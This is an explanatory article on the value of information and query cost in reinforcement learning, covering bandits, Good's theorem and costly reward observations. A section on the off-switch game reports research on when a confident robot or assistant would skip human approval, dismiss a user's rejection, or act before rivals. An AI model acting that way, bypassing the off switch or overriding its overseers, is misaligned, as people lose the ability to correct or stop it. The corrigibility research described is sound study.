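# Exploring, hedging or asking: value of information and query cost in reinforcement learning

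## The three choices and what each one costs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. The agent receives a numerical reward for each action and tries to maximize the total over time. At the start it does not know what reward its actions will bring, and it can deal with this in three ways. It can explore, which means taking an action partly to learn from the result and accepting any loss that follows. It can hedge, which means choosing the action whose worst plausible result is best (researchers also call this acting conservatively or pessimistically). Or it can ask, also called querying, which means getting an answer from an expert, a user or a reward source. Each answer has a query cost c, measured in the same units as reward.

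The standard example comes from medicine. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a doctor who sees how a patient responds to one treatment but never sees how the same patient would have responded to another. A doctor with a promising new drug can prescribe it and observe the result, stay with the old drug, or pay for better information first. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of clinical trials, where only expensive medical tests reveal how well a treatment worked.

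### A small example

The simplest setting for the choice is a bandit, where in each round an agent picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards, and its pick does not change the situation in later rounds. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The number of rounds is called the horizon.

Suppose a bandit has two actions and a horizon of ten rounds. The old action is known to give a reward of 0.5 every round. The new action gives either 1 every round or 0 every round, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the good case. The agent can learn which case holds from one trial of the new action or from one answer by someone who knows and tells the truth.

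That 0.4 is the agent's prior, its probability before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after the evidence. Here, one trial moves 0.4 to either 1 or 0, but most evidence is weaker. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) considers actions that succeed at unknown rates. For each action, an agent that initially considers every rate equally likely keeps one count for successes and one for failures, both starting at one. It estimates the rate by dividing the success count by the sum of the two counts, so two successes in five trials give 3/7. The posterior narrows slowly as the counts grow.

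Regret is the reward lost compared with a stated reference, usually the best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). In the example, a policy that knew from the start whether the new action was good would earn 10 if it was and 5 if it wasn't, which averages 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. An agent's average regret is 7 minus its average reward.

### What a trial or an answer can remove

Suppose instead that the new action's reward is drawn afresh in each round, with a 0.4 chance of being 1 and otherwise 0, and that the agent knows this. The first round looks the same as before, but the agent has nothing left to learn. The new action averages 0.4 and the old one gives 0.5, so the agent should choose the old one in all ten rounds without asking.

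The original example contains only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how the world works. The altered one contains only chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the agent knows the exact odds. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. More flips improve the estimate of the bias but don't make the next flip less random. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses the example of Tetris, where the shape of the next piece is chance, while a newcomer's ignorance of how the game behaves is epistemic.

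Gathering information makes sense only when the uncertainty is epistemic, and even then not always. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a situation with very noisy rewards can look highly uncertain even though every plausible model of it favors the same action, in which case a query cannot improve the decision. Novelty is no more reliable as a sign that a query will help, because the best action may be obvious in an unfamiliar situation and unclear in a familiar one.

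The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data can remove, is also ambiguous. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) adopts this definition and then raises the question of what "reducible" means. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the answer depends on which data the learner can get. In Young's construction, a hidden fair coin determines the outcomes in one region, but all the training data comes from another region, where the outcomes have nothing to do with the coin. Even a million of these data points leave the uncertainty unchanged, though a single observation from the first region would remove it completely.

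The running example has the same structure. The agent can play the old action a thousand times and its probability for the new one will still be 0.4. So an agent that hedges gives up reward and also learns nothing that could change its estimate. In the next round it faces the same decision, with one less round left to use an answer.

### Ten rounds, three totals

An agent that hedges plays the old action in every round because the new one could pay as little as 0. It earns 5. Its expected regret is 2, all from missed gains, since it has a 0.4 chance of missing an extra 0.5 in each of ten rounds.

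An agent that explores tries the new action in the first round. With probability 0.4, it gets a reward of 1 and repeats the action for a total of 10. With probability 0.6, it gets 0, returns to the old action, and collects 0.5 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 4.5. The average total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7. Exploring loses 0.3 on average, because there is a 0.6 chance that the trial fails and the agent misses the 0.5 that the old action would have given in that round.

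An agent that asks gets the full 7 and pays c. Against hedging alone, asking would be worth any price up to 2. But the agent can also explore, and exploring is cheap here, so asking is the best of the three only when c is below 0.3. An answer has to beat the better of the two alternatives. (The general formula behind this comparison is the value of information, which takes the same difference for any answer and any decision.)

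In the example, the answer arrives before the agent has risked anything. The agents that Krueger and colleagues study instead pay to see the reward of an action they are taking anyway, and see nothing if they don't pay. Krueger and colleagues therefore add c to the regret for every round in which the agent pays. Under that arrangement, the query does not spare the agent a bad first round, and trying the new action with payment earns 6.7 − c. If the agent tries the action without paying, it learns nothing, so the only alternative left is hedging, and the agent should pay up to 1.7.

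### Optimism, Thompson sampling and pessimism

In practice, one trial rarely reveals how good an action is, so an agent needs a rule for how long to keep trying. The obvious rule, playing the action with the best average so far, can fail. Foster and Rakhlin show this with two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. If the agent tries each once and then follows the averages, there is a 1/4 probability that the better action returns 0 on its only trial. The agent then never tries it again and loses 1/4 of a point per round on average for as long as it runs.

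The best-known fix is optimism. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus, then chooses the action with the highest score. The bonus shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the action has been tried. UCB may therefore choose an action because its average reward is high or because it has rarely been tried, and in the second case trying it reduces the bonus. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, UCB's worst-case regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of actions and the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

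Thompson sampling uses the posterior instead of a bonus. In each round the agent draws one set of average rewards at random from the posterior and plays the action that is best in that draw, so it plays each action with the posterior probability that the action is best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, two actions have succeeded 600 and 400 times in a thousand trials each, and a third has succeeded twice in five. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never picks the second action, whose long record is clearly worse than the first's, but it still tries the third because five trials are too few to rule it out as the best.

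Pessimism replaces the bonus with a penalty. The lower confidence bound algorithm (LCB) subtracts a margin from each action's average reward, with a larger margin when data are scarce, and picks the action with the highest result. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes LCB for agents that must learn from a fixed set of records. Its example of how following the averages can fail is nearly the reverse of Foster and Rakhlin's. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2, the others average 1/4, and one of those others appears in the records only once, with a reward of 1. An agent that follows the recorded averages picks that bad action because of a single lucky result, while LCB's penalty rules it out. Whether to guard against this mistake or the one in Foster and Rakhlin's example depends on whether the agent can try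 the actions again.

On the running example, UCB treats the new action as worth 1, tries it at once and earns 6.7. LCB treats it as worth 0, never tries it and earns 5. Thompson sampling tries it with probability 0.4 in each round until it has tried it once, and earns about 6.4. None of them ever asks to see a reward, and Krueger and colleagues explain why neither optimism nor Thompson sampling can be used to decide when to ask. Taking an action and asking to see its reward is always worse, by the query cost c, than taking the same action without asking, so a rule that only chooses options that might be the best one will never ask.

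Whether optimism or pessimism does better depends largely on the horizon. With one round left, exploring the new action earns 0.4 on average and hedging earns 0.5, because there is no later round to use the discovery. With two rounds left, exploring earns 1.1 on average and hedging earns 1. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) proves a general version of this result for agents that start with some old data. Over short horizons, when the data is spread unevenly over the actions, the pessimistic rule, LCB, does better than the optimistic one, UCB, measured against the policy that collected the data. Over long horizons UCB does better, because its worst-case regret against the best action grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while LCB's grows in direct proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's algorithm keeps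 a running budget for exploration, taking the pessimistic choice while the budget is short and the optimistic one when the budget is large enough. That seems the sensible default for an agent that does not know how long it will be in use.

### When the bad result is a trap

In a bandit, the harm from a bad trial is limited to one round because choices don't change the situation. A Markov decision process (MDP) can represent worse harm because it models a task with many steps. At each step, the agent is in some state, and its action brings a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. In an MDP, a policy specifies an action for every state, and the horizon is the number of steps.

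Even when it does no lasting damage, exploring an MDP can take a great many attempts. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock", a chain of states with one right and one wrong action at each. A wrong action ends the attempt, and only the end of the chain gives a reward. Choosing actions at random gets through 20 steps about once in a million attempts. Suitably optimistic methods need a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the length of the chain, but they still have to be able to start again after each failure.

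Suppose the agent in the running example cannot start again, and trying the new action when it is bad leaves the agent permanently in a state where every reward is 0. Exploring at once now earns 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the 5 that hedging still earns. Asking still earns 7 − c. Asking is therefore worthwhile for c up to 2, compared with 0.3 before, because the best alternative has fallen from 6.7 to 5 while the prior and the answer are unchanged. UCB explores at once, so its earnings fall from 6.7 to 4.

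| | Bad trial costs one round: 10 rounds | Bad trial is a trap: 10 rounds | Bad trial costs one round: T rounds | Bad trial is a trap: T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 5 | 5 | 0.5T | 0.5T |
| Explore at once | 6.7 | 4 | 0.7T − 0.3 | 0.4T |
| Ask | 7 − c | 7 − c | 0.7T − c | 0.7T − c |
| Asking is best when c is below | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 (from two rounds up) | 0.2T |

The trap also raises the probability of the good case needed to justify exploring. If a bad trial loses one round out of ten, exploring beats hedging whenever that probability is above 1/11. If a bad trial is a trap, the probability must be above 1/2, and a longer horizon does not lower that threshold.

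This agent has a prior, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider one that does not. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result. They argue that nearly all of learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that an agent can recover from any error.

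Sometimes the assumption is built into the definition of regret. Some authors compare the agent with the reference policy only on the states that the agent itself reaches. By that measure, an agent in the trap does as well as any policy could, because no action there earns reward. The expected regret of exploring the trap is then 0.3, the same as if the agent could get out. Measured against a policy that never entered the trap, it is 3. Plaut and colleagues use this stricter comparison, with a mentor as the reference, whose own run begins from the same starting state as the agent's. The mentor is an expert who, when asked, shows the action it would take in the current state.

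The answer in the example depended on cost, horizon and reversibility, and the same considerations appear in current work on far larger systems. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), an overview of agents that operate computers and robots, still treats the choice between acting, observing and asking as an open problem. It proposes that the agent weigh the cost of another observation, the chance that the observation settles the matter, whether the action is reversible, and the consequences of being wrong.

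These factors interact, and the effect of the horizon depends on whether the agent can recover from a bad trial. If a bad trial loses only one round, an answer is worth at most 0.3 whether the agent has ten rounds left or a hundred, because a trial would supply the same information for a loss of 0.3. But if a bad trial traps the agent, each further round adds 0.2 to the value of an answer, so with a hundred rounds left the agent should accept a query cost of up to 20.

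## Calculating what one answer is worth

The value of information is the average reward of deciding after an answer, minus the average reward of deciding without one, and the agent should ask when it exceeds c. In the ten-round example the expert always knew the truth, which kept the arithmetic short. If the expert can be wrong, the agent needs a few more steps:

1. List the available actions and the answers the expert might give.
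2. Work out how likely each answer is, and use Bayes' rule to find what the agent would believe after hearing it.
3. For each answer, find the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs.
4. Average these highest values, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
5. Subtract the expected reward of the action that looks best now, and compare the result with c.

The agent does all this before it asks, so it can calculate what an answer is worth without knowing the answer. If there are several possible questions, it repeats the calculation for each. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent ask the question with the highest value after subtracting c, and stop asking and act once no question has a positive net value. They use a language model to estimate the probabilities, but the rule is the same wherever the probabilities come from.

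### Perfect and sample information

Perfect information is an answer that settles the question. Let s be the unknown state of the world and U(a, s) the utility of action a in that state. (Utility is the general term in decision theory for how good an outcome is. Here it is simply the reward.) E is the average over the agent's beliefs. The value of perfect information is then

E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)].

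In the first term, the agent learns s and then picks the best action for it. In the second, it has to pick one action for all the states it considers possible. For a single round of the running example, the first term is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and the second is 0.5, so a perfect answer is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

Sample information is an answer y that is only evidence about s. The name comes from statistics, where the evidence is a sample of data. Its value is

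Σ P(y) × maxₐ E[U(a, s) | y] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers and E[· | y] is the average under the agent's beliefs after hearing y. Krueger and colleagues take this quantity from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Dong and colleagues also credit a 1966 paper by Howard.

The value of sample information can never be higher than the value of perfect information. So if c is above the value of perfect information, the agent can skip the query without estimating how reliable the expert is.

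### An expert who is sometimes wrong

Suppose now that the expert in the running example gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the new action is good or bad. Suppose also that the agent must commit: after hearing the answer, it picks one action and keeps it for all the remaining rounds. (An agent facing the trap is in the same position, because it can't return to the old action after a bad trial.)

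The expert answers "good" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. After that answer, the agent's probability that the new action is good rises from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. After "bad", it falls to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14. Each of these probabilities is also the new action's expected reward per round after that answer.

| | Answer "good" (probability 0.44) | Answer "bad" (probability 0.56) | Average |
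|---|---|---|---|
| New action | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| Old action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better of the two | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The agent follows the advice and averages 0.6 a round, compared with 0.5 if it doesn't ask. The answer is worth 0.1 a round, or 1 over ten rounds, which is half the value of a perfect answer.

An expert who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. The answer "good" raises the agent's probability that the new action is good to exactly 0.5, which only ties it with the old one, and "bad" lowers that probability, so neither answer gives the agent a reason to switch. Above 60%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.005 per round to the value of the answer. An expert who is right only 20% of the time is worth as much as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the agent knows this and does the opposite of what the expert recommends.

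The result changes if the agent does not have to commit. With ten rounds and no trap, trying the new action is worthwhile whenever the probability of the good case is above 1/11. A "bad" answer from the 80% expert lowers that probability only to 1/7, so the agent will try the action whatever the expert says, and the answer is worth nothing. The expert would have to be about 87% accurate for a "bad" answer to change the agent's decision.

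Two answers can be worth something together even when neither is worth anything alone. Suppose an agent that must commit can consult two experts who are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If both answer "good", the probability that the option is good rises to 0.6, and the agent should switch to it. This happens 24% of the time and gains 0.1 a round, so the pair is worth 0.024 a round. An agent that values one answer at a time will value the first at zero and never ask for the second. Krueger and colleagues warn about this problem when they discuss observing rewards. One more observation usually doesn't change which action looks best, so an agent that looks only one observation ahead stops observing too early.

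### Why a free answer cannot lower expected utility

The value of information was zero or more in every case so far. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it is never negative under certain assumptions, and the table above contains the whole argument. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, summarize the argument as a comparison between an average of maxima and a maximum of averages.

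An agent that decides now chooses one row of the table and gets that row's average, which is at most 0.5. An agent that decides after the answer chooses the best entry in each column, and those entries average 0.6. It could have stayed in the old action's row in both columns and averaged 0.5 again. It leaves that row only where another entry is higher, so its average can't end up lower. The argument works for any number of actions and answers. It relies on Bayes' rule, under which the beliefs after each answer, weighted by how likely the answers are, average back to the beliefs before, so the new action's row still averages 0.4.

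The gain is zero only if some action is best, or tied for best, after every possible answer.

Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence, when one based on little evidence can be correct given that evidence. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage included one in a 1954 book.

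The theorem concerns the average before the answer arrives, and a particular answer can still be bad news. In an example from Bradley and Steele, a coin toss selects one of two urns, one full of black marbles and one full of white. A bet on drawing a black marble wins 3 or loses 1, so an agent that bets without knowing the urn expects 1. If it can learn which urn was selected before betting, it expects 1.5, because it will bet only if the marbles are black. Half the time it learns that they are white, and its expectation drops from 1 to 0. It is still better off, because otherwise it would have bet and lost.

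The theorem depends on several assumptions. The information must be free, which requires more than having no price. Bradley and Steele explain that learning it must leave the utilities of the outcomes unchanged, which rules out a friend's offer to reveal the end of a novel. Learning must also leave the agent with the same options. The agent must maximize expected utility and hold a single probability distribution, since the theorem can fail for an agent that holds a set of them. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

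The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that no real agent should be certain of this, because exact updating is generally too hard to compute and any physical system can malfunction. If the agent gives even a small probability to updating wrongly, there is some decision in which it does better to refuse free evidence. This is most plausible when the agent is already nearly sure what to do, because it has little to gain from the evidence and could still misread it. This is hardly a concern for a small bandit, where updating takes one line of arithmetic.

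### Confidence and entropy as substitutes

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a threshold. Dong and colleagues object that this ignores the stakes. One of their test tasks mixes an animal guessing game, where a right guess earns 1, with medical diagnosis, where a right diagnosis earns 10. Suppose an agent is 90% sure in both, a wrong guess earns nothing, and one question would reveal the right answer. That answer is worth 0.1 in the game, where it raises the expected reward from 0.9 to 1, and 1 in the diagnosis, where it raises the expected reward from 9 to 10. At a query cost of 0.5, the agent should ask only about the diagnosis. No single confidence threshold produces that behavior, since a threshold of 95% makes the agent ask in both cases and a threshold of 85% makes it ask in neither.

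Another common substitute is to ask the question that removes the most uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and the agent in the running example, with its probability of 0.4, has 0.97 bits. A perfect answer removes all 0.97 bits and is worth 0.2 a round to an agent that must commit. Suppose the agent could instead ask about a third action, which gives a reward of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 every round with equal probability. A perfect answer would remove two bits, about twice as much, but would be worth nothing because the old action beats all four possibilities. An agent that chose its questions by entropy would still ask about the third action first.

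The value of the same answer to the same question depends on what the agent can do afterwards. The 80% expert removes about 0.27 bits of uncertainty on average in either case, but its answer is worth 1 if the agent must commit for ten rounds and 0 if the agent can experiment for itself.

In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) explains that when an agent has a limited number of actions, each is best over a whole region of beliefs, so evidence that moves the agent's beliefs within one region doesn't change its choice. Whitmeyer also proves that the value of a small amount of information depends on its form. Work by Radner and Stiglitz in 1984 had seemed to imply that a small amount is often worthless. In the form most useful for the decision, even a very small amount has positive value, while in the least useful form the first small amount is almost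 always worth nothing.

In the running example, the 60% expert removes about 0.03 bits of uncertainty and has no value. An expert who knows the truth 3% of the time, and otherwise admits to not knowing, also removes about 0.03 bits, but is worth 0.006 a round because it sometimes makes the agent certain.

### The off-switch game

The value of information also affects whether a machine will let people turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering one action, which has utility U for the human. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; turn itself off, for a utility of 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to permit it or press the switch.

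A rational human permits the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting produces U or 0, whichever is higher. Without waiting, the robot has to choose between acting and turning itself off according to the average of U. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

which is the formula for perfect information with two actions. Suppose the robot thinks U is 1 with probability 80% and −2 with probability 20%. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the robot waits, the human blocks the bad case and the expected utility is 0.8. Waiting is worth 0.4, exactly the expected loss that the human prevents.

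This value can't be negative as long as the human is rational, but it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence instead of 80%, waiting is worth only 0.02. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it will prefer not to wait if there is any chance the human will choose wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

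Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain the robot should be in a version where it first gets a noisy signal of what the human wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What mistakes take away

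*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the value of waiting for a human who makes mistakes can be calculated from five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. In the example, blocking 10% of good actions lowers the value of waiting by 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08, and permitting 10% of bad ones lowers it by 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.04. With both kinds of mistake, waiting is worth 0.28 instead of 0.4. If both error rates are one in three, waiting is worth nothing, and above that the robot does better by acting at once.

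People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who permits the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 1, the human in the example blocks the good action 27% of the time and permits the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 0.14. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of waiting is

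σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot).

The slope is the rate at which the probability of permission rises with U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the switch at random. So the robot should act without waiting when it is fairly sure of its plan and the human's response depends little on whether the plan is good. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

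Waiting can have a negative value here even though Good's theorem applies to the robot. Neth explains that a robot that waits gives up the option of carrying out the plan after the human rejects it. In Neth's example, an assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user, whose utility from the booking could be anything from −10 to 90 with equal probability. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. Waiting for a reliable yes or no raises this to 40.5, but an error rate above roughly 1.2% cancels the gain. At 2%, an assistant that could listen and then decide for itself would still expect a utility of 40, because it would book the hotel whatever the user said.

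Neth accepts the reply that an assistant with reasonable prior beliefs is right not to wait, since a rejection is probably a mistake if the assistant has good reason to be so confident. But the off switch was supposed to protect people from an assistant whose designers had specified its objective badly, and they could specify its prior just as badly. A wrongly confident assistant will dismiss the rejections that should have stopped it. This seems the most serious objection to relying on uncertainty alone, because the assistant would calculate the value of waiting from the same mistaken beliefs.

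Waiting can also be a mistake when the human is perfectly rational but lacks something the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and scores −1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5. If the assistant always waits for permission, the user does best to permit the code only on the new system, and the average score is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75. If it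 could tell the user which code it has, the user could always decide correctly, and the average would be 2.

### What the human's time takes away

All these values still have to exceed c, which here includes the human's time and effort. In the original example, the robot should wait only if c is below 0.4, or below 0.28 if the human makes mistakes 10% of the time. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe and nearly useless. When c is above zero, the best policy will sometimes act on an uncertain plan without asking. Freedman and Gleave don't regard this as a failure, provided the robot still turns itself off when told to.

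Asking a human takes up their attention, and the delay can also give a rival an advantage. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study several systems that can each wait for human approval. If two rival countries run such systems and each system expects that the other might act first, both may act without approval, even though each would have waited if it had been alone.

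Reducing mistakes can also take more time. Freedman and Gleave argue that people judge long, complicated plans less reliably than single actions, so a robot can get better answers by asking about one small step at a time. But the number of queries then grows with the length of the task. In the example, lowering the error rate from 20% to 10% raises the value of waiting by 0.12. If that takes two simple questions instead of one complicated one, the second question is worth asking only when c is below 0.12.

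## Deciding how long to keep paying for reward observations

In the original ten-round example, one look at the new action's reward tells the agent everything it needs. When rewards are noisy, one look tells it little, and it has to decide how many to buy. Krueger and colleagues, whose agents pay c to see the reward of an action they are taking anyway, call this problem the active bandit. Over T rounds, the agent's regret is

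E[Σ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)],

where the sum runs over the rounds, μ* is the average reward of the best action, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays in that round and 0 if it doesn't.

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, give content moderation as an example. The system has to act on a post at once, and it learns whether it acted correctly only if someone pays a person to check. Another example is a chatbot whose replies only human assessors can rate. Nothing but the price limits the number of checks. (A fixed budget of queries makes a different problem.)

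### Querying first and then stopping

Krueger and colleagues argue that an agent in an active bandit should do all its querying at the start. A round without a query leaves the agent with the same information and one fewer round to use it. So if a query wasn't worth c in this round, it won't be worth c in the next.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove a stronger version in *The Price of Knowledge*. For any policy that scatters its queries over the T rounds, there is another that makes its queries first, then repeats a single action to the end, and has no more expected regret, whatever the true rewards are. To build it, the agent simulates the original policy and carries out only the rounds in which that policy would have queried. It then picks one of the remaining simulated rounds at random and repeats that round's action to the end. If the original would have played A in 60 unqueried rounds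 and B in 40, the new policy commits to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, which gives the same average reward. Moving the queried rounds to the front makes no difference, because the unqueried rounds give the agent no information.

The proof assumes that the agent faces the same choice, with the same average rewards, in every round. An agent that serves many kinds of users may be right to skip the query for a familiar user and make one when an unfamiliar user arrives.

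In the plain active bandit, the agent only has to decide what to observe and when to stop. Optimism and Thompson sampling can help with what to observe, but neither would ever lead the agent to incur the query cost. Krueger and colleagues add that no rule that scores each action separately can work, because the choice between two actions can depend on a third.

When each reward is a success or a failure, the agent can in principle find the exact solution by working backwards from the last round through every possible record of results. But the number of records grows like T to the power 2K, where T is the number of rounds and K is the number of actions. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10¹⁶ records, so in practice people use approximations.

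### How many observations to buy

A rough calculation gives the right order of magnitude. Suppose the agent buys m observations and then commits to the action that looks best. The observations cost cm. An average of m noisy results is typically off by about 1/√m, so the chosen action may be worse than the best one by about that much in each of the T rounds. Leaving out constants, the total cost is

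cm + T/√m.

The first term rises with m and the second falls. Setting the derivative with respect to m, c − T/(2m^(3/2)), to zero gives m = (T/2c)^(2/3). The total is then about 1.9 × c^(1/3) × T^(2/3), of which one third comes from queries and two thirds from imperfect choices.

| Rounds (T) | Query cost (c) | Queries | Spent on queries | Lost by choosing imperfectly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
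| 10,000 | 1 | 292 | 292 | 585 | 877 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 73 | 585 | 1,170 | 1,754 |
| 80,000 | 1 | 1,170 | 1,170 | 2,339 | 3,509 |

If each observation costs eight times as much, the agent buys a quarter as many and its total cost doubles. If the horizon is eight times as long, the agent buys four times as many observations and its total cost quadruples, so the cost per round halves.

Tucker and colleagues turn this calculation into an algorithm called Fixed-N, which runs an ordinary bandit algorithm such as UCB and pays to observe only the first m rewards. If the ordinary algorithm's regret over n rounds is at most b√n for some constant b, the right number is m = (bT/2c)^(2/3). The guarantee assumes that the algorithm does no worse per round after it stops observing than it did on average while it was still learning. Tucker and colleagues say that UCB and Thompson sampling meet this condition.

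They also prove that no algorithm can beat c^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Their proof uses a set of coins that pay 1 for heads, all fair except one with an edge of about ε. Finding that coin takes about 1/ε² flips, which cost about c/ε², and failing to find it loses about εT. When ε is (c/T)^(1/3), both amounts equal c^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so the agent loses about that much whether it searches or gives up. With 10,000 rounds and a price of 1, this edge is about 0.046 and both amounts are about 464.

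In an ordinary bandit, worst-case regret grows only with the square root of T. Krueger and colleagues trace the difference to pairs of actions that are nearly equal. Telling apart two actions with a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 observations. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse action loses only 0.01, or 100 in all. If each observation costs 1, the agent pays 10,000 for the same knowledge. (In the theory of partial monitoring, where what an action reveals is separate from what it earns, problems with this T^(2/3) growth are known as "hard".)

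So when two actions are close enough, the agent should stop trying to find out which is better. Fixed-N can't do this, because it buys the same number of observations however the results turn out. Tucker and colleagues' Worth-it-Width algorithm can. It keeps a range of plausible averages for each action and stops paying in either of two situations: the ranges have separated, or the largest gap that is still plausible has fallen below

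(8c × log(2KT/δ)/T)^(1/3),

where δ is the accepted probability that the ranges are wrong. Below this width, committing to the wrong action costs less than finding the right one. With two actions, 10,000 rounds, c = 1 and δ = 0.5 (the value used in the paper's experiments), the width is about 0.21. That is a good deal larger than the 0.046 of the rough calculation, since the algorithm's ranges have to hold in every round.

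Which action the agent observes also matters. In simulations, a version of UCB that paid until the ranges separated did about as badly as one that paid in every round. UCB soon plays the better action most of the time, so it observed the worse one too rarely to rule it out. Worth-it-Width instead observes whichever of the two leading actions it has observed less.

All these rules require T as an input. When T is unknown, Tucker and colleagues start with a guess and double it each time the agent runs past it, keeping the earlier observations. In their test on real data, this did not worsen the performance of any of the algorithms.

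### When no observation is worth its price

If the price is high enough, it is best to make no observations. In the rough formula, the total exceeds T once c is above 4T/27, which is about 1,480 for 10,000 rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can lose at most T however badly it chooses, so at such prices it does better to pick an action and never query. Krueger and colleagues likewise note that when c is large, an agent with a prior may do best to choose the action that looks best under that prior and never query.

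A prior can greatly lower the cutoff. In the ten-round example, the cutoff for an agent that must commit is at most 2, the value of perfect information. An unreliable source lowers the cutoff further, but the agent can't find the new cutoff by calculating the value of a single answer.

### Why pricing one observation at a time stops too early

Suppose this agent can consult any number of independent experts who are each right 60% of the time, instead of just two. The calculation that gave 0 for one answer and 0.024 a round for two extends to larger batches:

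| Answers bought together | Value per round | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.008 |

The third answer adds nothing either, since two answers of "good" and one of "bad" produce another tie. So an agent that estimates the value of only one answer at a time can stop too early partway through a series as well as at the start.

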